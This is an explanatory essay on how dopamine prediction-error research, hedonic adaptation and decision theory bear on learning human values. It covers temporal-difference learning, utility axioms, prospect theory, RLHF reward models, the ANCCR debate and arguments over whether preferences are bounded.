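# What reward prediction error and hedonic adaptation imply for learning human values

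## Reward, utility and how machines learn what people want

Reward prediction error is the difference between how well things turn out for an animal or a learning machine and how well it expected them to turn out. Hedonic adaptation is the gradual weakening of people's emotional response to a lasting change in their circumstances, as when a pay rise stops pleasing the person who got it. Neuroscientists study prediction error mostly through dopamine, a chemical released by certain midbrain cells, while psychologists study adaptation mostly by asking people how they feel. Both ideas now appear in arguments about value learning, the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, usually to train an AI system to act on it.

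The question is whether we can infer the structure of human preferences from facts about a brain signal. Dopamine cells respond to outcomes relative to expectation, and no cell can fire without limit. Some writers conclude that human wants must also have a ceiling, or depend on comparison or a starting point, and that a machine that learns human values should model them this way. That conclusion requires several further inferences: from the signal to the quantity it helps an animal learn, from that quantity to felt happiness, from happiness to what a person cares about and would endorse on reflection, and from there to the labels engineers use to train models. Judging any of these steps requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, decision theory and machine learning.

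### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Reward* is the signal that such learning drives a system to obtain more of; in a brain, the word covers the innate signals that drive learning, such as the taste of juice to a thirsty monkey. *Value* is a forecast of reward. It is the expected sum of all future reward from a situation, with later rewards counting for less:

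V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A learner that waited for every future reward before checking its forecast would learn very slowly. The temporal-difference method, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, gets round this by checking each forecast against the next one:

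δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The quantity δ is the temporal-difference error, the standard formal version of reward prediction error. The learner then moves its forecast a little in the direction of the error. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule as V(now) ← V(now) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and one step later an animal receives a drop of juice worth 1. Suppose also that γ is 1, α is 0.5, and the value of waiting in the dark stays at 0 because nothing there predicts the light. On the first trial, the light has no value yet, so the error is 0 when it comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. The value of the light then rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0.5 at the light, because the animal now expects more reward than it did in the dark, and 0.5 at the juice.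 On the third trial, the errors are 0.75 at the light and 0.25 at the juice. After many trials, all of the error occurs at the light and none at the juice. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reported the same pattern in the firing of monkeys' dopamine neurons.

As the value of the light climbs towards 1 and stays there, the error at the juice vanishes, but the juice is still worth 1 on every trial. An error of zero means the forecast was correct, whatever the size of the reward. Within each trial, the errors at the light and the juice add up to the juice the animal received (0 + 1, then 0.5 + 0.5, then 0.75 + 0.25, and 1 − 1 when the juice fails to come), so in this simple case the relative signal keeps all the information about the total. The arithmetic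 also has no ceiling, so if the juice were worth 1,000, every number in the example would be a thousand times larger.

The reward term, r, can itself vary. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal values the same stimulus differently depending on its internal state and its past experience of that stimulus. The subtraction in the error formula neither produces nor explains this variation in r.

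### Utility

Utility is a concept from decision theory that describes choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces it with a person who ranks three holiday destinations, with Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, such as 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 1,000. Choices among guaranteed outcomes determine only the order of the options, so averages of these numbers are meaningless. For example, a pair of options numbered 2 and 4 has a higher average than a pair numbered 0 and 5, but changing the 5 to 10 reverses the comparison while keeping the options in the same order.

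We can get the missing information by offering the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the odds until the two options seem equally good. If they seem equally good when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this procedure yields a consistent set of numbers if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries. The ranking must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. Any outcome ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some lottery between those two. Finally, mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, must not change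 the preference (the independence axiom). Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of these numbers, which are called the person's *utility function*.

The utility numbers are unique only up to a positive rescaling and a shift. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can score 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5 (four times the first set plus one), and both sets describe the same person. Utility therefore has no natural zero or unit, and without further assumptions it cannot show that Cardiff means more to one traveller than to another. It also does not measure how good Cardiff will feel on arrival. Economists distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome gets in choice, from *experienced utility*, how good the outcome feels when it comes.

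### Bounded, relative and reference-dependent preferences

Preferences are *bounded* when their utility function has a ceiling and a floor, however good or bad outcomes become. For example, if a passenger cares only about catching the 9:40 train, catching it scores 1 and missing it scores 0. Arriving an hour early is no better than arriving with a minute to spare.

We cannot tell from choices without risk whether a person's utility has a ceiling, because for any utility u that starts at zero and rises without limit, u/(1 + u) ranks the options in the same order and never reaches 1. A ceiling affects choices that involve gambles. Suppose a person's utility runs from 0 to 1 and a sure thing scores one half. That person will never swap it for a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize and the worst outcome otherwise, however large the prize. If utility had no ceiling, some prize would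 be large enough. So the claim that human preferences are bounded is about how people would trade probability against very large stakes, and it has to be defended as a claim about such choices.

Preferences are *relative* when an option's worth depends on the other options or on the range of outcomes around it. For example, a job-seeker might have two offers, one paying £100 a month more and the other ten minutes nearer home. When the travel times for all the jobs on the shortlist are within 15 minutes of each other, the job-seeker values each minute saved at £12 a month and so prefers the nearer job. After a third job an hour further away is added to the list, the job-seeker values each minute at only £5 a month and prefers the better-paid job, although neither of the original offers has changed.

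A person with *reference-dependent* preferences weighs gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the status quo or an expectation. For example, a homeowner who paid £300,000 for a house turns down an offer of £290,000, but would have accepted it if they had paid £250,000.

A person's preferences could have any one of these properties without the others. The passenger's preferences are bounded, but they do not depend on which other trains run or on what the passenger expected. The job-seeker's preferences depend on the shortlist, but each extra pound of pay can add the same value without limit, and the present job need not matter. The homeowner compares offers with the purchase price, which other bids do not change, and can always want more money. The properties can also overlap. If the options on offer shape what someone expects, and that expectation is the reference point,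 then reference-dependent preferences are also relative.

A standard objection to taking relative preferences at face value is that the worth of a fully specified option should not vary with what it is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to the philosopher John Broome. Either the context changes how the person perceives the option, and the description should include it, or it makes no difference. On this view, "a job with a long commute for this shortlist" and "a job with an ordinary commute for this shortlist" are two outcomes, and a plain utility function can cover both. This redescription may well make the person's choices consistent with the axioms of utility theory. But it does little for a machine whose records include the job and omit the shortlist, because those records will still show the same person choosing both ways between the same two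 jobs.

### The prospect-theory value function

Reference dependence has a well-known formula. It comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built to describe choices that expected utility gets wrong. In one of their demonstrations, 156 money managers chose between bets on the next day's Dow-Jones index, and 53 per cent of them picked a combination that breaks the independence axiom. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, assign a gain or loss of x the worth

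v(x) = x^a if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^b if x < 0

They call v a value function, but it does not forecast reward. The amount x is measured from a reference point at zero. Exponents below 1 represent diminishing sensitivity, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, for losses as well as gains. A λ above 1 represents loss aversion. The full theory also distorts probabilities, giving small ones too much weight.

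Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, and a median λ of 2.25, from the choices of 25 graduate students. With those figures, a gain of $100 scores about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. The typical student wanted a possible win of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a somewhat lower figure for λ, a mean of 1.955.

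An average of this kind hides people who differ in direction. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,524 subjects and classed about three quarters as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses. The experiments also bear on whether people measure gains and losses from the status quo or from what they expect to earn. In one of them, 500 people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50 per cent chance of earning 20 cents a row, and otherwise got a fixed sum that their work could not affect. That sum was very likely to be $20 in one condition and very likely to be nothing in the other. This difference should affect how much people work only if they measure from what they expect to earn, and it should then have opposite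 effects on loss-averse and gain-seeking people. More loss-averse subjects responded more strongly on average, which supports expectations as the reference point. An analysis of the same data that ignored these differences between people would have found little or no support for the idea. Campos-Mercade and colleagues add that expectations do not explain everything their subjects did.

An expectation that serves as a reference point has much the same form as V(now) in the temporal-difference formula, which partly explains the appeal of the step from dopamine to preferences. But the error δ adjusts a forecast, whereas v summarises choices between sums of money, and Tversky and Kahneman needed no neural data to estimate it. Their function also has no upper bound. Each tenfold increase in a gain multiplies its value by about 7.6, however large the gain, so accepting prospect theory does not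 commit anyone to the view that preferences are bounded.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most familiar method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic three-step recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF once dominated the later stages of language model training, but developers now use it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

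The human data are mostly comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new date, and the other suggests saying that the student was busy and the professor will have to deal with it. A labeller marks the polite one as better.

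To turn such marks into numbers, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the labeller has a 50 per cent chance of preferring a response if both rewards are equal, 73 per cent if its reward is higher by 1 and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. The formula follows from a simple account of how the labeller chooses, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) classes as a random utility model. The labeller perceives each reward with some random noise added and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the noise is independent for each response and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, this account gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

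The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Engineers adjust it to make the observed choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Suppose the network initially scores the polite email 0.5 and the rude one 1.5. It then gives the labeller's choice, the polite email, a probability of 27 per cent, for a loss of 1.31, and training raises the polite score and lowers the rude one. Once the polite email scores 2 points higher than the rude one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores much less.

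In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the average score. A penalty with weight β keeps its probabilities close to those of the starting model. Zeng and colleagues derive an ideal solution in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and the results are then normalised. If one response scores 2 points more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 7.4 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.5. The size of the differences in reward therefore matters in training, as well as the order in which the responses rank. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula as its basis.

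Labellers choose between two finished texts, and choices that involve no gamble reveal only the order of people's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two rewards from how consistently labellers choose: if they pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's reward is 1 higher. A learned reward therefore measures how reliably people prefer one response, which can differ from how much they care. A misplaced comma that every labeller notices can produce a wider gap than a serious problem they disagree about. The comparisons also do not set a zero point for the scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all the responses to one prompt does not change the model's predictions, so the data cannot establish that a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

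*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally states the central assumption that a single reward function of prompt and response underlies every comparison. This assumption combines three claims.

- There is one fixed reward function, the same for all labellers and at all times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual corollary, that disagreement between raters is noise around a stable target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that pooling many people's comparisons yields a single score shaped by the way they were pooled, and no neutral human preference.
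- The scale is the same everywhere. A gap of 1 has to mean 73 per cent for careful and careless labellers alike, on easy prompts and on hard ones.
- The labeller's state does not matter. The function has no place for fatigue, mood, or what the labeller saw or expected a moment earlier.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies an assumption behind all three: that the labeller had a preference to begin with and that the task captured it. Real labellers violate several of these assumptions.

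This formula fits some of the three properties of preferences better than others. A bounded reward function fits as it is, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require rewards to grow without limit. Relative preferences do not fit, because r(A) has to stay the same whatever B is. Reference-dependent preferences fit only when the prompt fixes the reference point. If the reference point varies between labellers or over the course of a day, the reward model can only average over it.

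## What the dopamine signal says about value, and what it leaves out

Midbrain dopamine neurons fire most when something good happens that the animal did not expect. Schultz and colleagues drew this conclusion from recordings of single neurons in the ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra of alert monkeys. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a little fruit juice in its mouth, and the burst was much the same for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not cause this burst. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved this way.

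In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first its dopamine neurons fired after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light and nothing else marked it, so the monkey's brain must have predicted when the juice was due.

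Later experiments showed that dopamine activity can cause learning as well as accompany it. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. This effect is called blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how rats did learn about the added cue when experimenters artificially activated their dopamine neurons. Suppressing the neurons had the same effect on learning as a disappointing outcome.

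The human evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes a brain-scanning study in which reward regions responded to unexpectedly large or small sums of money but not to sums people fully expected. In a drug study, some people took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's effects. The L-DOPA group had larger error signals in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and won more money. But scanners measure blood oxygen over seconds, and only some cells in the midbrain regions release dopamine.

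Even in animals, the pattern describes the population better than it describes individual cells. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that, of 44 reward-responsive neurons in rats, 13 changed their firing significantly when an unexpected reward arrived, and 7 did so when an expected reward did not arrive.

### A predicted reward keeps its value

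In the worked example of the light and the juice, an error of zero meant only that the forecast was correct. The juice still had value to the trained monkeys. A monkey still reached for the lever as soon as it could, and its neurons fired less when an expected reward was missing, which would not have happened if the juice had become worthless. The dopamine signal therefore reflects the value of a fully predicted reward when that reward is missing.

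For example, an employee who is paid on the same day each month isn't surprised when the salary arrives, but would complain the same day if it didn't. Someone who recorded only the employee's surprises would then have a long run of zeros followed by one large negative number, and would be wrong to read the zeros as indifference to the salary.

The error depends on what the animal expected, but the forecast that the error trains does not have to depend on those expectations. In the simple juice task, the forecast settles at the full value of the juice whatever the animal believed at the start. Inferring relative or reference-dependent preferences from these recordings therefore requires further evidence about the forecast or the reward itself. That evidence could include Schultz's (2017) finding that the dopamine response follows economic utility, or the rescaling of value signals to the range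 of rewards on offer, but each would need a separate argument to support the inference.

### The dispute over what dopamine neurons compute

This reasoning assumes that dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this in 2022 with a model of causal learning called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). Whereas a temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a cue, an ANCCR learner waits until something important happens, such as food arriving, and then works out which cues came before it. In this model, dopamine controls the backward-looking learning.

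Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, give the rule that turns the backward association into a forecast:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones in an hour and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. The chance that a drop was preceded by a tone is 100 per cent. Multiplying that by the ratio of drops to tones, 10/100, gives a 10 per cent chance that a tone leads to a drop.

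The model implies that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer. The backward association changes only when a reward arrives, while the estimates of how common rewards and cues are change all the time. For the rule to work, both have to cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must count ten times as much. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this in thirsty mice that heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. With about a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation. With ten minutes between trials, they needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups therefore needed about the same total training time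 to learn.

The rule failed when the gap was an hour, as those mice needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted 1.3. Over the shorter gaps, ANCCR fitted the licking much better than a standard temporal-difference model. A temporal-difference model whose learning rate Burke and colleagues scaled by hand came closer, but it still needed more total training time as the gaps grew, and it did not reproduce the size of the final dopamine response. These results are strong evidence against the usual assumption that each pairing of cue and reward teaches a fixed amount. They are weaker evidence against prediction errors themselves, because a theory could describe the error correctly but be wrong about the learning rate.

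In another kind of test, an animal gets extra rewards that do not follow the original cue. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found that unsignaled extra rewards made mice lick less at the cue and reduced the dopamine response to it. Extra rewards signaled by a different cue had neither effect. ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference, because the share of rewards that follow the original cue falls in both cases. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as support for the temporal-difference rule, provided that the errors depend on what the animal believes is happening in the task. But *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* describes a similar experiment with two foods, in which a causal-learning model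 matched the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model.

To study forgetting, Jeong and colleagues then taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time, and stopped rewarding A until the mice ignored it. Mice that heard only A during this phase relearned it within a few trials once its rewards resumed, so they had kept the memory. Other mice also heard B, which was still rewarded. Of these, 40 per cent never relearned A, and the rest did so as slowly as they had first learned it. Rewards that arrived without A had apparently erased the memory of A. This happened even when the B rewards began days after the mice had stopped responding to A, which is hard to explain if, as is usually thought, the old memory is preserved under a separate mental context. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine activity as the B rewards arrived, the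 memory of A survived.

Evidence from brain circuits favours the older account. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard stimulated a class of neurons in the striatum of mice and saw a burst of dopamine activity followed by a delayed dip. A circuit that adds its input and subtracts it a moment later computes approximately the change in value from one moment to the next, which is the core of the temporal-difference error. The circuit worked this way even in untrained mice. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the finding does not totally rule the model out, because ANCCR also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one.

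Some dopamine activity doesn't look like a simple prediction error. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. An accurate forecast should produce no error on the way. These ramps may carry value or motivation. They may also be prediction errors that arise because estimated value curves upwards near the goal, which Dudhabhate and Costa describe as a straightforward change to the standard model. If the estimate goes 1, 4, 9, 16 over four steps and γ is 1, the errors are 3, 5 and 7, which is a ramp. Something about how the animal represents distance must then stop learning from flattening the curve. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* offers an ANCCR explanation instead. If ramps do carry value, part of the dopamine signal is not relative to expectation.

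Dopamine neurons can also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine supports learning links between stimuli that bring no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa discuss two possible explanations. Different dopamine neurons might track several values in parallel, or dopamine might signal errors in predicting many features of the world, including value. If the second explanation is right, a burst might mean only that the animal got a different flavour from the one it expected. An observer who read that burst as "better than expected" would wrongly infer that the animal preferred the new flavour.

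In simple tasks, the prediction-error account therefore describes many dopamine neurons well, particularly those that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, but it is less successful as a complete theory. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or abandon it. Neither outcome would add much support to the argument about human preferences. If ANCCR is right, dopamine helps an animal learn what causes the things it already finds important, so the signal reveals even less about how important they are. If the temporal-difference account is right, the formula takes the worth of a reward as an input, r, and the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that how the brain determines this worth is still unclear.

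### Wanting, liking and predicted value

Experimenters often infer what an animal predicts from its behaviour, such as licking before water arrives. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* suggests that this inference can be wrong. When extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and water, the amount of licking followed the dopamine response rather than the cue's value. Dopamine may therefore affect how strongly an animal acts in the moment, as well as what it learns.

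The psychologist Kent Berridge has defended a stronger version of this idea for decades. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and tested animals after depleting their dopamine. They argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, a property they called incentive salience, and concluded that it is responsible neither for the pleasure of a reward nor for learning to predict it. Berridge calls this attraction *wanting*, which can differ from a considered wish, and calls the pleasure of receiving a reward *liking*.

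In the best-known demonstration, which *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes, animals had learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste. Experimenters then depleted the animals of sodium, a state that laboratory animals almost never experience, and the cue changed from repellent to attractive. In the simplest temporal-difference model, this should not happen so quickly, because the cue's stored value is negative and can change only through new prediction errors, which require the animal to taste the salt again. Berridge (2023) argues from cases like this that desire can separate completely from learned predictions, and that an animal can even want an outcome that it remembers and predicts to be bad.

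A defender of prediction can reply that the brain could remember that the cue means salt and then work out what salt is currently worth to the body, instead of relying on a stored value. Some evidence supports this, since dopamine responses to a particular food fall at once after experimenters reduce the food's worth to the animal. The salt experiment is still hard to explain this way, because the animal has never needed salt before and so has no experience on which to base a forecast. At the least, the experiment is a striking example of r changing with the state of the body. Berridge's stronger conclusion, that the desire contradicts the animal's prediction, depends on what counts as the prediction.

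Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disputes that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge thinks, calling the dissociation "apparent". In Rolls's theory, genes or learning specify certain goals, and the same specification produces both the motivation to reach them and the emotion felt on reaching them. It would be efficient for evolution to work this way, but a common origin does not guarantee that motivation and emotion always stay together. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* cites experiments in which cues for M&M's or cigarettes led people to consume more even when they were already sated.

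The 1998 claim that dopamine plays no part in learning to predict rewards now looks too strong, because activating dopamine neurons is enough to overcome blocking. The more modest claim that dopamine also changes how attractive something is right now has held up better. This effect makes it harder to learn values from behaviour. If someone takes another handful of sweets because the bowl is in view, the choice is evidence that seeing the bowl made them want the sweets, but weaker evidence that they expected to enjoy the sweets or were glad to have eaten them.

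### If people pursued prediction errors themselves

So far, this section has treated prediction errors as a means of learning about reward. A more radical possibility is that people want the errors themselves, and choose what to do partly because they expect it to turn out better than they expect. This is coherent, though it sounds contradictory, if a person's general sense of which projects go well can differ from their specific forecast for each project. Gershman (2025) works out the mathematics in *Subjective functions*.

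Gershman's starting point is a learner that chooses its own goals. If it simply picked the goal with the highest value, it would go back to the nearest achievable goal again and again, like someone who keeps solving the same maze. People usually lose interest in a maze once they have solved it. Gershman therefore proposes that the learner picks goals by their expected prediction error, which is the ordinary formula for value with errors in place of rewards:

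U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

To see what this amounts to, we need to separate the true value of a situation, V, from the learner's current estimate of it, V̂. The errors use the estimate. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ for the successive situations, the first three terms of the sum are:

δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

When we add them up, the γV̂(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γV̂(s₁) in the second, and the same happens with V̂(s₂) in the next pair. What remains is the discounted rewards, minus the estimate at the start, plus one leftover term, γ³V̂(s₃). As the sum gets longer, the leftover term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the estimates do not grow without limit. The discounted rewards average out to V, so

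U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

The expected total of all future errors is the amount by which the learner currently underestimates the value of its situation. In the juice example from the previous section, if the animal values the light at 0.5, the only error still to come after the light turns on is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the animal values the light at 1, no errors remain after the light turns on.

The derivation also assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the learner adds up the errors. But each error changes the estimate, so the formula describes how attractive a goal is at one stage of learning.

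A learner that pursued only errors would ignore anything it already knew to be good. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on value and the rest on expected error:

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

At α = 1 this is ordinary value. At α = 0 it is pure error-seeking.

Suppose a man can spend his Saturday at a café he knows well or at a first pottery class. The café has a value of 10, which he estimates correctly. The class has a value of 5, but he estimates it at only 2. If he maximizes value, he picks the café, 10 to 5. If he maximizes prediction error, he picks the class, because it scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the café scores 10 − 10 = 0. The mixed objective subtracts only a fraction 1 − α of his estimate from the value, so the café scores 10 − 10(1 − α) = 10α and the class scores 5 − 2(1 − α) = 3 + 2α. The two scores are equal at α = 0.375, and he switches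 from the class to the café as α rises past that point.

The class becomes less attractive as his estimate of it rises. After a few lessons the estimate might be 4, and he would then choose the café if α were above about 0.17. Once the estimate reaches 5, he chooses the café at any α above zero. The values stay at 10 and 5 throughout, but someone who watched him over these weeks would see him prefer pottery and then the café, and might conclude that his tastes had changed. A machine that inferred values from his first few Saturdays, assuming that people choose what is worth most to them, would rank the two goals in the wrong order. To rank them correctly, it would also have to estimate his expectations and his α.

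This reversal can happen only between goals. Suppose he has settled on pottery and is comparing two ways to learn it from where he now stands, a good teacher with a value of 5 and a mediocre one with a value of 4. If his estimate for learning pottery is 2, a pure error-seeker scores the teachers 3 and 2. If his estimate is 20, the scores are −15 and −16. The good teacher wins by 1 either way, because the same estimate is subtracted from both values. Like shifting a utility function by a constant, this leaves every choice among these plans unchanged, including choices between gambles. It requires a single estimate for the goal and the starting point. If he kept a separate estimate for each teacher, the two teachers would behave like two goals, and an underrated mediocre teacher could win.

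Of the three properties in the previous section, expected prediction error has only reference dependence, with the person's own estimate as the reference point. It is not bounded, because the scores grow in proportion to the values and estimates. It is also not relative, because the score for pottery does not depend on whether the café is open. So even if people did pursue prediction errors, only reference dependence would follow, and it would disappear from comparisons between plans that share a goal and a starting point.

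It is much less certain that people pursue positive prediction errors. As evidence, Gershman cites hedonic adaptation and a study linking people's momentary happiness to recent prediction errors. The account also explains why some people avoid information. If they are too optimistic, their estimated value V̂ is higher than the true value V, so future errors will be negative on average. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. Children's behavior also fits the account. When experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but children they invited to play a game preferred pencils they had to jump for.

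One of Gershman's examples fits only with an extra assumption. People often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays somewhat less in total. Gershman's explanation is that errors before a goal roughly track how fast estimated value is rising. But if both series start from the same estimate, the formula above favors the one with the higher discounted total. When the two pay the same amount overall, that is the falling series, because it pays more early on. The explanation works only if people underestimate the rising series by more, and the payment studies Gershman cites don't establish that they do.

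A person who wanted pleasant surprises could also cheat by keeping expectations low. If the man in the example lowered his estimate of the pottery class from 2 to 0, its expected error would rise from 3 to 5 even though the class had not improved. Gershman answers that a learner who inflates errors by learning slowly loses value, which matters to anyone with α above zero. Gershman adds that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to this self-deception. Nobody has measured α in people. Gershman also leaves open whether the theory can predict which goals people choose, and whether dopamine has any causal role in choosing them.

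## Whether saturating signals and satiety make preferences bounded

Gershman's formula has no ceiling because it puts no limit on the numbers that go into it. A brain does have limits, since a neuron can fire only so many times a second and release only so much of its transmitter. Some people argue from these limits to bounded preferences:

1. Firing rates and transmitter levels have a maximum.
2. The brain uses them to represent how good or bad an outcome is.
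3. So there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be for a person, and human utility functions are bounded.

Defenders of the argument add that twenty lashes do not hurt twice as much as ten, that the pleasure of a drug levels off as the dose rises, and that people struggle to distinguish one large number of victims from another. They also say that some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime and so cannot affect a human decision.

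The usual reply is that a finite system can represent an unbounded function. A person with a finite brain can understand f(x) = 3x, which has no upper bound. Similarly, a person can believe that it is always better for fewer people to be tortured, and that belief applies to any number of victims. Unbounded utility also doesn't require any outcome to be infinitely good or bad, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one.

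A rule about order doesn't determine whether utility has a ceiling, though, so the critics need a gamble. Suppose someone must choose between n deaths for certain and a gamble with a 99.999 per cent chance of 2n deaths and a 0.001 per cent chance of none. If the badness of deaths has a ceiling, then for some large n, 2n deaths are barely worse than n deaths, and the small chance of saving everyone makes the gamble better. Someone who would refuse the gamble at every n must think that each doubling of the death toll multiplies the badness by at least 1.00001, so that enough doublings would exceed any ceiling.

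Many people would say that they would always refuse, but their actual choices could not confirm it. Going from one death to the population of the world takes only about 33 doublings, and the badness has to grow by just 0.033 per cent in total over those doublings, which a bounded function can easily do. The critics' case depends on extending a principle far beyond any choice a person will face, and the defenders deny that the extended principle describes a human being.

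People's insensitivity to large numbers also doesn't settle whether preferences are bounded. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, cite an experiment in which one group would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as another group would pay to save 20,000. Someone who thinks preferences are bounded could read this as a limit on how much people care about birds. Russell and Isaacs read it as a bias. The experiment's design gives their reading some support because each group considered only one number, so the result doesn't show that someone who saw both would be indifferent to saving the other 18,000 birds.

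### A neuron with a ceiling

A limited signal can still distinguish rewards of any size. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire at 100x/(1 + x) spikes per second in response to a reward of size x. A reward of 1 produces 50 spikes per second, a reward of 99 produces 99, and a reward of 999 produces 99.9. The rate never reaches 100, but it always rises with x, so it preserves the ranking of all rewards. A brain region that received this signal could even compute the exact reward, because x = rate/(100 − rate).

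Real neurons are noisy. Suppose each reading of the firing rate is off by a random amount, typically about one spike per second. Rewards of 1 and 1.1 produce rates 2.4 spikes per second apart, so comparing one reading of each ranks them correctly about 95 per cent of the time (if the noise is bell-shaped and independent between readings). Rewards of 99 and 999 produce rates only 0.9 spikes per second apart, so the same comparison ranks them correctly only about three quarters of the time.

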